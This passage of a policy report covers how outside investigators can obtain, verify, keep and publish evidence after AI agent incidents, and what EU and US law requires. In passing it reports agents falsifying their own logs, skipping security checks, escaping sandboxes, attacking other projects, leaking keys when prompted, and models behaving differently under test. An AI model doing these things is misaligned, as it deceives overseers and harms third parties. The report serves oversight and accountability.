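| Secure room | Bulk material: training records, code and users' conversations | Methods, which readers remember, and the investigator's theory, if the developer can watch the screen | Reading transcripts, scaffold code and training records, and discovering what to ask next |
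| Secure enclave | The weights from the investigator, and the investigator's tests from the developer | Whatever the approved program lets out | Fixed experiments with many repetitions, and automated searches of private records |
| Remote interface | The weights, if the developer limits outputs | The investigator's tests, which the developer can record, and the model's skills, if outputs are plentiful | Quick reruns and experiments on activations, where each result suggests the next test |

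Most investigations should begin with both a remote interface and a secure room, because these let investigators change their plans as they learn more. The payment case might need nothing else. An enclave is worth the delay when the developer could benefit from knowing the test, such as when an investigator wants to check a repair on situations the developer has not seen. The developer should then have the enclave and a mock model ready before the investigator asks, because approval will already be slow.

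## How can investigators tell that the evidence is complete and genuine?

Secure rooms, enclaves and remote interfaces let investigators study whatever the developer supplies. But the developer or an agent may have altered the records, some records may be missing, and the model supplied may not be the one that acted. Investigators have to check for each problem separately, because one transcript can be genuine while others are missing.

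### Has anyone changed the records?

Hashes, the short fingerprints that identify software in an enclave, can also show whether a record has been changed. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches it. In a hash commitment, a developer can give an outsider the fingerprint of a log today and the log itself in a year, and the outsider can check that the log hasn't changed. The fingerprint keeps the log secret only if nobody can guess the log's contents. If a record must be either "confirmed" or "not confirmed", anyone can compute both fingerprints and see which one matches, so the developer should add a long random number to the record before hashing it.

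In a chained log, each fingerprint is calculated from the new entry and the previous fingerprint. Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, but a toy version shows the principle. Each entry has a number, and its fingerprint is the remainder after multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7 (starting from 0), adding the entry's number and dividing by 101. The table applies this to the agent that paid £40,000 to a fraudster. In the last column, someone has changed the second entry to "confirmed", which changes its number from 52 to 25.

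| Entry | Number | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the email | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Check returns "not confirmed" | 52 | 70 | 43 |
| Agent changes the bank details | 8 | 94 | 6 |
| Agent sends £40,000 | 33 | 85 | 75 |

Altering one entry changed every later fingerprint, so an investigator who holds only the original final fingerprint, 85, can tell that this log is not the original. A forger could easily defeat this toy version by giving the last entry the number 43, which brings the final fingerprint back to 85. With SHA-256, no known method could find such an entry in a practical time.

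But a forger who controls the whole log can recompute the chain. The fingerprints 17, 43, 6 and 75 are consistent with the forged entries, and only a comparison with the original 85 would expose the forgery. Someone else must therefore already hold that number. A fingerprint that the developer deposits a week after the incident proves only that nobody has changed the log since the deposit. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders must still trust the operator if the operator holds the tamper-evident log. It proposes recording fingerprints on a blockchain, but a timestamping service or an escrow holder could do the same job.

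This is ordinary technology that Amazon's cloud business offers customers for their activity logs, as AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* explains. Every hour, the service writes a digest containing the fingerprints of that hour's log files and the signature of the previous digest. A checking tool works backwards through the digests and reports any period it cannot validate because a digest is missing or invalid. An AI developer could send an outsider one SHA-256 fingerprint an hour, or about 280 kilobytes a year.

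A chain protects a record only after it is written. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) described a log in which an intruder who took over the machine could neither read earlier entries nor secretly alter them. In a later message, quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), Kelsey explained that the machine authenticates each entry with a key and then replaces the key, using a calculation that nobody can reverse. He added that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

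AI agents have already falsified records of their own actions, and METR argued in October 2026 that developers should treat the tools for observing agents as security-critical. The logging system should therefore run on machines that the agents cannot control. It should record what passes between an agent and its tools without relying on the agent's own software to report it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into agents' records. A hash chain over the agent software's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

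### Is anything missing?

Although a chain can reveal that someone removed an entry, it can't reveal an event that was never recorded. If the payment agent had also opened another supplier's file without being recorded, the four fingerprints would still be 17, 70, 94 and 85. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident logging system for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

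*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* argues that one authenticated record can be enough to prove that an agent broke a rule, provided investigators know everything the agent had permission to do. Proving that it never broke the rule requires independent records that would have shown any violation, so a developer can't clear its model with its own logs, even if it has signed them carefully.

Routine deletion is the most innocent explanation for a gap in the logs. The European Union requires some logs to be kept for at least six months, which helps, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that the law does not specify what to record about tool calls, memory or delegated work. A developer could keep its logs for the full period and still lack the entry an investigator needs. When a developer deletes logs, it should at least keep their fingerprints and record what it deleted, when and under which rule.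 Investigators could not recover the contents, but they could tell scheduled deletion from a file that disappeared the day after an incident.

Investigators can best check the evidence by comparing it with records that the developer doesn't control. A victim's server logs show which commands arrived and when. A cloud provider's records show which machines ran, for how long and how much data they sent. Suppose the provider billed for 1,000 hours of GPU time during a test, but the transcripts account for only 800. Crashed runs might explain the other 200 hours, but the developer should have to show that they do. Small differences in timing are less suspicious. Pustozerova and colleagues mention delays and inconsistent clocks among the problems of reporting on agents spread across many machines, so two genuine logs may put the same events in a different order.

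When there are too many events to compare, investigators can take a random sample, as they did with the agents' messages after the Hugging Face attack. If they pick 59 actions at random from a victim's logs and find all of them in the developer's transcripts, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% are missing. They have to sample the outside record, because transcripts the developer withheld can't appear in a sample of those it supplied. Sampling is also likely to miss a single damning omission. If a developer withheld one transcript out of 1,300, a random check of 100 would have less than an 8% chance of including it.

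Interviews can reveal categories of evidence that sampling would miss. Investigators could ask several engineers separately which systems recorded a run, then compare their answers with the developer's catalogue. An engineer might mention a debugging log that the legal department did not know about.

### Huawei's source code

British officials spent years trying to establish that the code they had reviewed was the code in use. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) examined the Chinese company's equipment for British telecoms networks. The centre belonged to Huawei's British business until November 2020, but its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. They read source code, but the equipment runs a binary, the executable file that a build process produces from source code, so the review was of little use if the binary came from different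 code.

HCSEC first tried to match Huawei's source code to its binaries in 2011. The attempt failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the code (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2020). In December 2016 Huawei promised to supply everything, including the software needed for the build, and it appears to have sent the full code from 2017. But in its report on work done in 2018, the HCSEC Oversight Board still could not be confident that the reviewed code had produced the binaries in British networks. Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, some of its tools could give different results from the same code, and components with identical version numbers differed significantly. HCSEC had managed a repeatable build of one product, but no British operator could deploy that version.

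By the end of 2019 HCSEC had matched eight builds. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still doubted this would last, because Huawei was treating each match as a special project rather than a normal result of its build process. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2021), Huawei provided another year's matching builds as expected and promised to extend the practice to all carrier products it sold in Britain.

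The NCSC did not think that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Huawei's engineering was so disorganised that the company would have struggled to prove its code genuine even with complete goodwill. An AI developer could have the same difficulty if it can't say which of several slightly different versions ran on a given day. Multiple versions were a problem for HCSEC too, which in 2019 had to analyse five versions of one 5G base station for four operators.

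The board also insisted that the NCSC must be free to choose which products HCSEC examined, after a contractual matter limited that choice in 2020. An AI investigator should likewise choose which runs and model versions to check. Otherwise, the developer could prepare a few that match perfectly and leave the rest in disorder.

### Is this the model that acted?

Weights should be easier to match than source code. Each time a machine loads the weights file, the developer can record the file's fingerprint in the run's log. Investigators can later compare it with the fingerprint of the file they are given, or have an enclave confirm which file it has loaded. But developers often convert weights before use, for example by rounding them to save memory, and the converted file has a different fingerprint from the training checkpoint. Developers therefore need to fingerprint and keep the file they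 actually ran.

If nobody did this, investigators have to compare the supplied model's behaviour with that of a trusted copy. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) tests statistically whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. For example, if the trusted copy answers "yes" to a question in 140 of 200 trials and the supplied model does so in 110, the two probably differ, because identical models would produce a gap that large only about once in 500 comparisons.

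Such tests are fairly easy to defeat. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that they did no better than chance when a provider used a different model for 20% of answers. It also found that different serving software could make the right weights fail the test, so investigators might wrongly accuse a developer. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that an intermediary might recognise test questions and send only those to the advertised model.

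Incident investigators also have an advantage over customers, because they hold a long sample of what the original model wrote. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores a service's answers by the probability the claimed model assigns to them, without generating new answers for comparison. Investigators who could see the supplied model's probabilities could score the incident transcript in a similar way. If the model often assigned almost no probability to the agent's next word, it would probably be the wrong model or be running with the wrong settings. A match would mean little unless the transcript was genuine, since a developer could have used a substitute model to generate a new transcript.

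### Why an honest replay may not match

Repeating the run and getting exactly the same words would be stronger evidence. The developer would have to record the seed, the number that starts the random choice of words, but even that is often not enough. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes 1,000 answers from OpenAI's 4o-mini that began to differ at certain words, even though the prompt and seed were the same.

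Much of the variation between replays comes from rounding. A computer that kept only three significant digits would add 1,000 + 4 + 4 and get 1,000, because it would round 1,004 down each time. If it added the two fours first, it would get 1,008 and round that up to 1,010. Chips keep more digits, but they still round, and the order in which they add numbers depends on how many users' requests they are processing together. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports how often a replayed agent takes the same action, because an identical run isn't guaranteed.

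Exact replay is possible under controlled conditions. *EigenAI* (2026) reports 10,000 runs on two separate machines with Nvidia H100 chips and the same software, in which every result matched to the last bit. The older A100 chip gave slightly different numbers. If a developer ran its agents this way and kept the random seeds, investigators could choose a few hundred steps at random from a transcript, repeat them on the same type of chip, and see whether the outputs matched. This could work well for detecting changes to what the model wrote. It can't show whether the recorded replies from websites and tools are genuine, because investigators would have to feed those same replies into the replay.

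### Proving which model answered

A cryptographic proof of inference would let investigators check that a particular model produced an answer without having the model's weights. It relies on checking a calculation with far less work than doing it would take. For example, multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers in the standard way takes a billion multiplications. Checking a claimed result takes only about three million, by multiplying both sides of the equation by the same 1,000 random numbers and seeing whether they agree, and a wrong result would almost never pass. Zero-knowledge proofs combine shortcuts of this kind with cryptography that hides the weights.

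For years, zero-knowledge proofs took too much computation to be practical for large models. According to *Sable* (2026), which presents a competing proof system, zkLLM handled models of up to 13 billion parameters in 2024, and the later zkGPT took about 22 seconds to prove a run of the small model GPT-2. Even in February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than ordinary use of a model.

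In November 2026 Anthropic and researchers at several other institutions released a much faster system, FlashProve. As Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains, a provider first commits to a model and can then prove that each response came from it. The team tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the costs:

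- The provider spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights, which then covers roughly 16 million requests.
- One H100 chip produces proofs at about 110 tokens a second, at 72 to 94 times the computing cost of normal use.
- The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 megabytes, and anyone can check it on an ordinary processor in about 20 seconds.

Before FlashProve, the only proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

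At 110 tokens a second, one chip could prove 200 reruns of 10,000 tokens each in about five hours. The same chip would need more than a year for the 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face attack if they averaged three million tokens, not counting the extra time that long texts take. A thousand chips could do that work in about ten hours, at a high but not unreasonable cost for a large developer.

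A bigger obstacle, which Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*, is that FlashProve proves a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while providers normally serve models that use rounded decimals. The two can diverge on long texts or when two words are almost equally likely, and then an honest provider can't produce a proof. Song is promoting a rival system, but the objection is serious for investigators, who care about what the model wrote in July, not what a whole-number version would have written. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic also doesn't guarantee that FlashProve's paper, its formally verified protocol and its running code all match, and calls the work "intermediate progress".

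Song's own system leaves the normal calculation unchanged and checks random samples of it afterwards. At the default settings, this would let a provider replace just under half the words in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much work. Song designed the system to catch providers that save money by substituting a cheaper model, and explicitly does not guarantee that it will catch small changes to the output. In the payment case, changing "not confirmed" to "confirmed" would be enough to mislead an investigator.

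Customers need such proofs more than incident investigators do. Song rejects replay for customers because they don't have the weights, the hidden instructions or the seed. Investigators could use all three on the developer's machines or in an enclave without taking a copy. A fingerprint taken before the incident and an exact replay would therefore often serve them better than such proofs.

### What would stay hidden

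A developer could adopt most of the useful checks now. It could send hourly fingerprints of its logs to an outside party, keep its logging system where the agents can't access it, and record the fingerprint of every weights file it loads. These checks need few resources and would make it hard to rewrite an old log or substitute another model unnoticed. Exact replay takes more preparation because the developer has to choose suitable software and save the seeds before an incident. Proofs of inference are practical for a few short answers from a model prepared in advance, but not yet for reconstructing what hundreds of agents did over a week.

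These methods would not expose an event that no system recorded and no outsider saw. If an agent misbehaved in a data centre that its developer owned, without touching anyone else's computers, the developer could leave out the entire run. Investigators would have no victim's log or cloud bill to compare, and the fingerprints of the remaining records would all match. The methods would also miss a false entry made before the log was first fingerprinted, or an instruction that a manager gave aloud. Even with the right weights, a replay can mislead investigators if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

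Several engineers would usually know about an omitted run, and all of them would have to keep quiet.

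## Who should hold the evidence, and who decides what is published?

Once investigators have checked the evidence, somebody has to keep it safe and decide how much of it the public can read. In 2026 AI developers mostly did both. An outside body could take over either job, but it might leak the developer's secrets if it is careless, or withhold the findings if it is too cautious.

### Five candidates

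Anthropic wants its evaluators to have expertise in testing advanced models and to be independent, meaning they hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Anyone who keeps evidence from an incident also needs good security, legal protection when litigants demand the evidence, and the freedom to publish findings that the developer dislikes. The table gives a rough judgement of five candidates.

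| Holder | Expertise | Independence | Security | Protection from legal demands | Freedom to publish bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit evaluator | High, but few staff | May refuse company money, but needs invitations | Modest | A contract, which a subpoena usually overrides | Whatever it can negotiate |
| Government institute | High in a few countries | Needs companies' cooperation, but not their money | Potentially high, with vetted staff | Exemptions from freedom-of-information law | Fair, though ministers may object |
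| Commercial escrow agent | In storing software, not in how AI behaves | Lives on fees from the parties | Good for sealed files, unproven for running models | A contract | None, because it doesn't investigate |
| Court-appointed neutral | Depends on the person | High | Often relies on the parties' premises | A judge's order | Reports to the judge, who may keep the report secret |
| Statutory board | Slow to build | High, if politicians can't dismiss its members at will | Slow to build | As strong as the statute | High, if the statute gives it the last word |

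A confidentiality clause does not normally block a subpoena, so someone suing a developer could demand transcripts from a non-profit that had studied them. A developer that expects this will share less. Government institutes have to answer freedom-of-information requests, though British and American law both make exceptions for trade secrets. Giving AI evidence the kind of protection that American law gives cockpit recordings would require a new statute.

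An investigator may also have helped to cause the incident. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access before the model attacked a real software project, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, the configuration error was in an outside evaluator's test environment. IT Brief New Zealand reported that the evaluator, Irregular, was conducting its own investigation. Both bodies were right to examine their own procedures, and the institute deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing incident. But neither should be the only one to decide whether its procedures were at fault, which is the same reason aviation keeps its investigators separate from its regulator.

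Several bodies can share the work, since no candidate is good at all of it. An escrow agent that stores encrypted logs doesn't need to understand AI, and an investigator who works on the developer's machines has little to store. Until a legislature creates a board, a non-profit or government institute could investigate while the developer keeps the weights and an escrow agent holds the logs. A court's neutral expert is more useful for settling disputes among these parties.

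### METR's security

METR has published more than most evaluators about how it protects companies' secrets and where it has failed. METR (2026) sorts the data it handles into four classes, from least to most sensitive:

- Published data, such as transcripts on its website.
- Unpublished results from public models, and the keys that give access to those models.
- Outputs from private models, hidden chains of thought, and keys to models that are private or lack their usual safeguards.
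- Companies' most sensitive information, such as their training processes, release dates and internal incidents.

An incident investigator works mostly with the last two.

In March 2026 a METR researcher who had no access to those two classes was running AI agents on a personal rented server. A flaw in the server's software, which was largely written by AI, silently disabled the login, and the server was open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and prompted one of the agents to reveal its access key. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of a developer's public models, which METR had been getting free. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use enormous amounts of computing and it received no bill.

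In May, a group of attackers who apparently wanted money, and perhaps access to advanced models, began probing METR's systems. They used AI agents to look for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent staff fraudulent messages. During the same period, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer could have let an outsider read unpublished data. The viewer's database was meant to contain only results from public models, but someone had accidentally included sensitive ones. METR had taken the viewer's query service offline after a tip about the attackers, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug, which an independent security researcher eventually reported. The attackers had tried the query service in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read anything private.

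METR's internal barriers worked in the March incident because the researcher had no sensitive keys. In the May incident the barriers had already failed, and the data stayed private only because the attackers did not find the bug. METR calls both incidents near misses. It has since hired a security lead, shut down old systems and moved its public services away from its internal ones.

As of February 2026, METR already had elaborate confidentiality rules. It sorted information into six levels, gave each unreleased model an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and let only the researchers working on a model see its outputs. It warned staff not to put secrets in the names of calendar events, which a meeting room's display might show, and not to bet on prediction markets about things they knew privately. It also warned that confirming METR lacked access to something could reveal information.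 These rules are sensible, but the March server was outside the systems METR controlled, and codenames don't prevent someone from copying a file into the wrong database.

Secrecy also makes an investigation harder to check. If only three people at METR may read a transcript, their colleagues can't point out that they have misread it. METR lets its staff make specific, publicly supported points about developers, but asks them to avoid sweeping judgements outside official statements. So the outsiders who know most about a company may be less free than others to talk about it.

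METR's incidents don't show that it is unusually careless, since an evaluator that has published nothing about its security may have had worse ones. But METR had far fewer staff than the companies whose secrets it was guarding, and well-funded attackers want those secrets. Investigators therefore have a strong reason to use sensitive material on the developer's premises and take away only notes and results.

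### What developers have been able to cut

METR's agreements also give the best record of who decides what the public sees. Most of them governed risk assessments of a company's models or practices, not incident investigations. The terms are still relevant to incident investigators, who have to negotiate with the same companies over the same kinds of secrets, and at a time when the companies have more to fear from the result.

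| METR's work | What the developer could do | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Cut its own report before publication | METR had read both versions and found the cuts justified on balance |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Withdraw silently, or cut or anonymise its own information | Any cuts that METR considered highly relevant to its conclusions |
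| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Cut nearly anything that was not public | Whether the cuts mattered to the conclusions |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 2026 | Veto publication | Anthropic had cut nothing |
| Assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Cut anything that was not public | Anthropic had made cuts, and which findings depended on them |

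These terms have improved unevenly. Some of METR's older agreements required it to submit evaluation reports to the company for approval. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, none of the four participating companies had that right, and METR called this "a meaningful improvement". Five months later, Anthropic could still veto one review, because METR had agreed to that review before Anthropic announced its newer terms. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that, under the newer terms, the company cannot veto the conclusions of the METR team working in its offices.

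Anthropic did not use its veto, but an unused veto can still affect a report. Authors who know that one sentence could block the publication of months of work have a reason to soften it, and readers will never see the stronger version. A right to redact is less dangerous because it can remove a passage without blocking the whole report.

*Our approach to working with AI companies*, published in October 2026, sets out METR's current principles. In line with these, METR secured the right to disclose any redactions in the November assessment and whether they mattered. This right doesn't restrict what a developer may cut, but it makes it much harder to cut material secretly.

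### The November redactions

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The finding reached a wide audience, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the doubled pace in its summary. But Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

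The evidence that remained is much weaker than the conclusion. It centres on an index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, the scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable calculations give 1.1 to 2.9, as Bot Mutiny reported. A figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR had other reasons to prefer a figure near two, but readers can't examine most of them. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

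Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In its October statement on evaluators, Anthropic gave a second reason, that some safety information would be useful to malicious actors. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

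This argument is unusually strong for this study. METR was investigating what makes AI research faster, so its best evidence was likely to be a partial guide to speeding it up. Anyone worried about the pace of AI development has reason to hesitate before publishing that. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of having the report at all.

The argument against publication is weaker for incidents. An account of what an agent did, what it had read and which safeguard failed reveals little about how to train a better model. Details of an attack could help criminals, but usually only until someone fixes the weakness. Passages about training are harder to judge, because explaining the behaviour may also reveal a valuable training method.

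Publishing information that helps competitors can also be desirable. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, points out that social and legal barriers make it hard for companies to share detailed information with rivals privately. They learn about each other's safety work mainly from public information, which is often too vague to copy. If one developer discovers that a common kind of training task teaches agents to break out of their sandboxes, every other developer should know. A rule that lets companies cut whatever might help a competitor would let them cut that finding too.

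Critics object that readers have to take the conclusions on trust. METR partly agrees, writing in its assessment that the redactions leave readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa reports. Cotra argues that outside scientists will generally have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying about what it saw, but should be able to judge for themselves what the evidence means. The November assessment falls well short of this. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to put it together. Other scientists' opinions would have been most useful on that evidence.

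### Do invited investigators soften their findings?

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It says its funding comes mainly from donations by foundations and individuals, with a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its assessments any conflicts it can't remove.

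But METR uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it evaluates, and it can't evaluate them without their permission. That looks like operational dependence by Anthropic's own definition of independence. Gyges also points to the staff's social ties and to METR's use of a shared research centre that hosts some AI companies' employees, and argues that the rules accountants follow would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

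METR has admitted that these relationships affected its work on the *Frontier Risk Report*. They were one reason it let companies withdraw silently and challenged relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that wasn't particularly relevant, and it tried to avoid inviting striking comparisons between companies. A commenter on METR's summary concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

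These admissions are less damaging than they sound, because leaving out a claim that one can't defend is ordinary good practice. It is more serious that a company could withdraw without readers being told. If one had done so after seeing an unfavourable private draft, readers would not have known that it had taken part, and the published report would have made the industry look safer than METR had found it.

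METR has also published findings critical of its hosts. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other things, it objected that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly framed questions. In November, METR disagreed with Anthropic again, over whether Anthropic's models might have crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic kept inviting METR back and gave it more access.

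This is reasonable evidence that an invited evaluator can criticise its host's reasoning, but not good evidence about incidents, because each criticism was either accompanied by agreement or made without claiming that Anthropic had caused harm. No invited investigator has yet publicly concluded that a developer's negligence caused a serious incident, and the August agreement with OpenAI ruled out the questions that could have led to that conclusion.

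Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and Accenture, a consultancy, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. More evaluators would make each company less dependent on METR's availability, but would also make it easier for a company to choose a lenient one. Cotra's solution, which works only if the developer allows it, is for evaluators to publish their evidence and methods so that outsiders can tell which ones are careful.

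### Better terms for publication

The easiest improvement is to tell readers what is missing. Sato, a METR employee, did this informally when someone asked about the redactions in METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. He said they covered details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report, and that none of them affected METR's conclusions. The November assessment went further and included a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss.

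Such a statement relies on the evaluator's judgement of what matters. METR acknowledges that companies removed some interesting supporting details from the *Frontier Risk Report*, and that the text doesn't note these cuts because METR did not consider the details important enough. Marking every cut where it occurs, with a category such as "training compute" or "security weakness", would remove most of that discretion. Giving a category wouldn't always be possible, since METR found some of the November redactions hard to describe without revealing the secret. In those cases the mark could state only that a cut exists.

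Readers should also know whether anyone has assessed the reasons for a cut, because they could easily assume that an outside review covers those reasons. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, it compared the public version with the complete one and judged the cuts. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on non-public evidence, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

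Disclosure doesn't settle disagreements over what to publish, and under the 2026 agreements the developer usually wins them. Both sides could instead choose a neutral referee, before any incident, to decide. The developer would have to show that publishing a passage would give a competitor or an attacker something specific they don't already have, and the investigator would have to show that a finding depends on the passage. The referee would need to see only the disputed passages, so the developer wouldn't have to open all its files to another body.

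Suppose a report gives the size of a training run and says that an agent learned to skip security checks because the run rewarded it for finishing within ten minutes. The developer objects to the whole sentence. The referee could remove the run's size, because it might help a rival, but keep the ten-minute reward, because readers need it to understand the cause and look for it in other models. If the commercially sensitive details can't be separated from the explanation of the cause, the public interest in preventing another incident should usually prevail. American air accident law gives the investigating board the final decision for much the same reason.

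Some secrets need protection only for a while. An investigator can publish the finding at once and hold back the details of a security weakness until the affected companies have repaired it. Training methods stay valuable longer, but they presumably go out of date sooner if companies are improving their models faster. A redaction could therefore expire after six months unless the developer persuades the referee to renew it. Delaying the finding itself would be a mistake, because other developers may be training models in the same way.

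Different readers could also receive different versions. METR has proposed that developers share some information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, according to a machine-written summary in PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. After an incident, officials might get everything except the weights and users' private conversations. Other developers would get a technical account of the cause and the fix, but not the company's computing budget or release plans. The public would get the findings, the sequence of events and as much of the evidence as possible.

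The version for other developers would be the hardest to arrange. Cotra says that people have tried private sharing between laboratories and found it very difficult. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes a far more extreme proposal, *Plan A*, in which an agreement between the United States and China would let any AI researcher see nearly all AI research. Separate versions would then be unnecessary, but the plan would require a treaty. A technical notice about one incident, which the investigator writes and the referee checks, requires much less of everyone.

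Public and private versions of a report can also differ. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate slightly under a factor of two in a private version and considered it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was accurate as an estimate but left out the uncertainty. Readers learned about the difference only because an outsider had seen both versions and was free to describe it, so every incident investigator should have the same right.

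## What can the law make a developer hand over?

Developers consented to all the access they gave outside investigators in 2026, and they could refuse next time. A law needs three separate duties to take away that choice. A duty to report makes a developer tell an authority that an incident has happened. A duty to preserve stops the developer from deleting the evidence, and a duty to give access lets an outsider examine it. American air accident law imposes all three on an airline, but AI laws usually begin with reporting and often impose no other duty.

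| Law | Report the incident | Preserve the evidence | Give access to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Yes, "without undue delay" | Some documentation, but not every transcript or model | Yes, if the Commission demands it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Yes, normally within 15 days | Logs for at least six months | Yes, to national authorities |
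| California's SB 53 | Yes, within 15 days | Only the full versions of documents published with redactions | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, within 72 hours | No specific duty for incident evidence | No |
| American civil lawsuits | No | Yes, once a party should expect a lawsuit | Yes, if the evidence is relevant and the burden proportionate |

### Europe can demand the model

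The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Article 55, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, requires these providers to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the providers. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a law firm's guide, lists what counts as serious: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

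Hacking doesn't clearly fit this list. OpenAI's agents downloaded private code from Hugging Face, and lawyers could argue for months over whether that was serious harm to property. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, partly fills this gap. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and commits them to keep the information they gather about an incident for five years. But a developer that gathered 80 transcripts and let the rest expire might still comply.

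The Act has a better preservation rule for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. After a serious incident, the provider must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. The six-month minimum for logs is also one of the high-risk rules. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, an amending law has postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Even once they apply, they would not normally cover a developer's hacking tests.

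The Commission's powers of access are much stronger. Under Article 91, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, it can request the documents the Act requires and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. That could include transcripts and internal messages. If the answers are not enough, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The Office can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Commission's panel of independent scientists. In either case, the Commission can demand access through an interface or other technical means, "including source code".

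Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this access can include the weights, the machines that host the model, and every level of access that employees have. The provider may not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the provider can't work out which theories they are testing.

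As written, this is more access than any outside evaluator negotiated in 2026. But neither article mentions questioning staff, so officials who wanted to know why OpenAI's on-call team let the ExploitGym run continue would probably have to ask in writing, and they would receive an answer that the company's lawyers had checked. The articles also don't require a developer to save a model or its logs before a request arrives.

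### Secrets in the Commission's hands

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. These bodies may request only data strictly necessary for their work, which is a legal version of the minimum disclosure set. They must also secure the data and delete it once they no longer need it. Outside experts must accept the same duties. Deletion reduces the risk of theft but could destroy evidence that becomes important after a second incident, so the developer should have to keep its own sealed copy.

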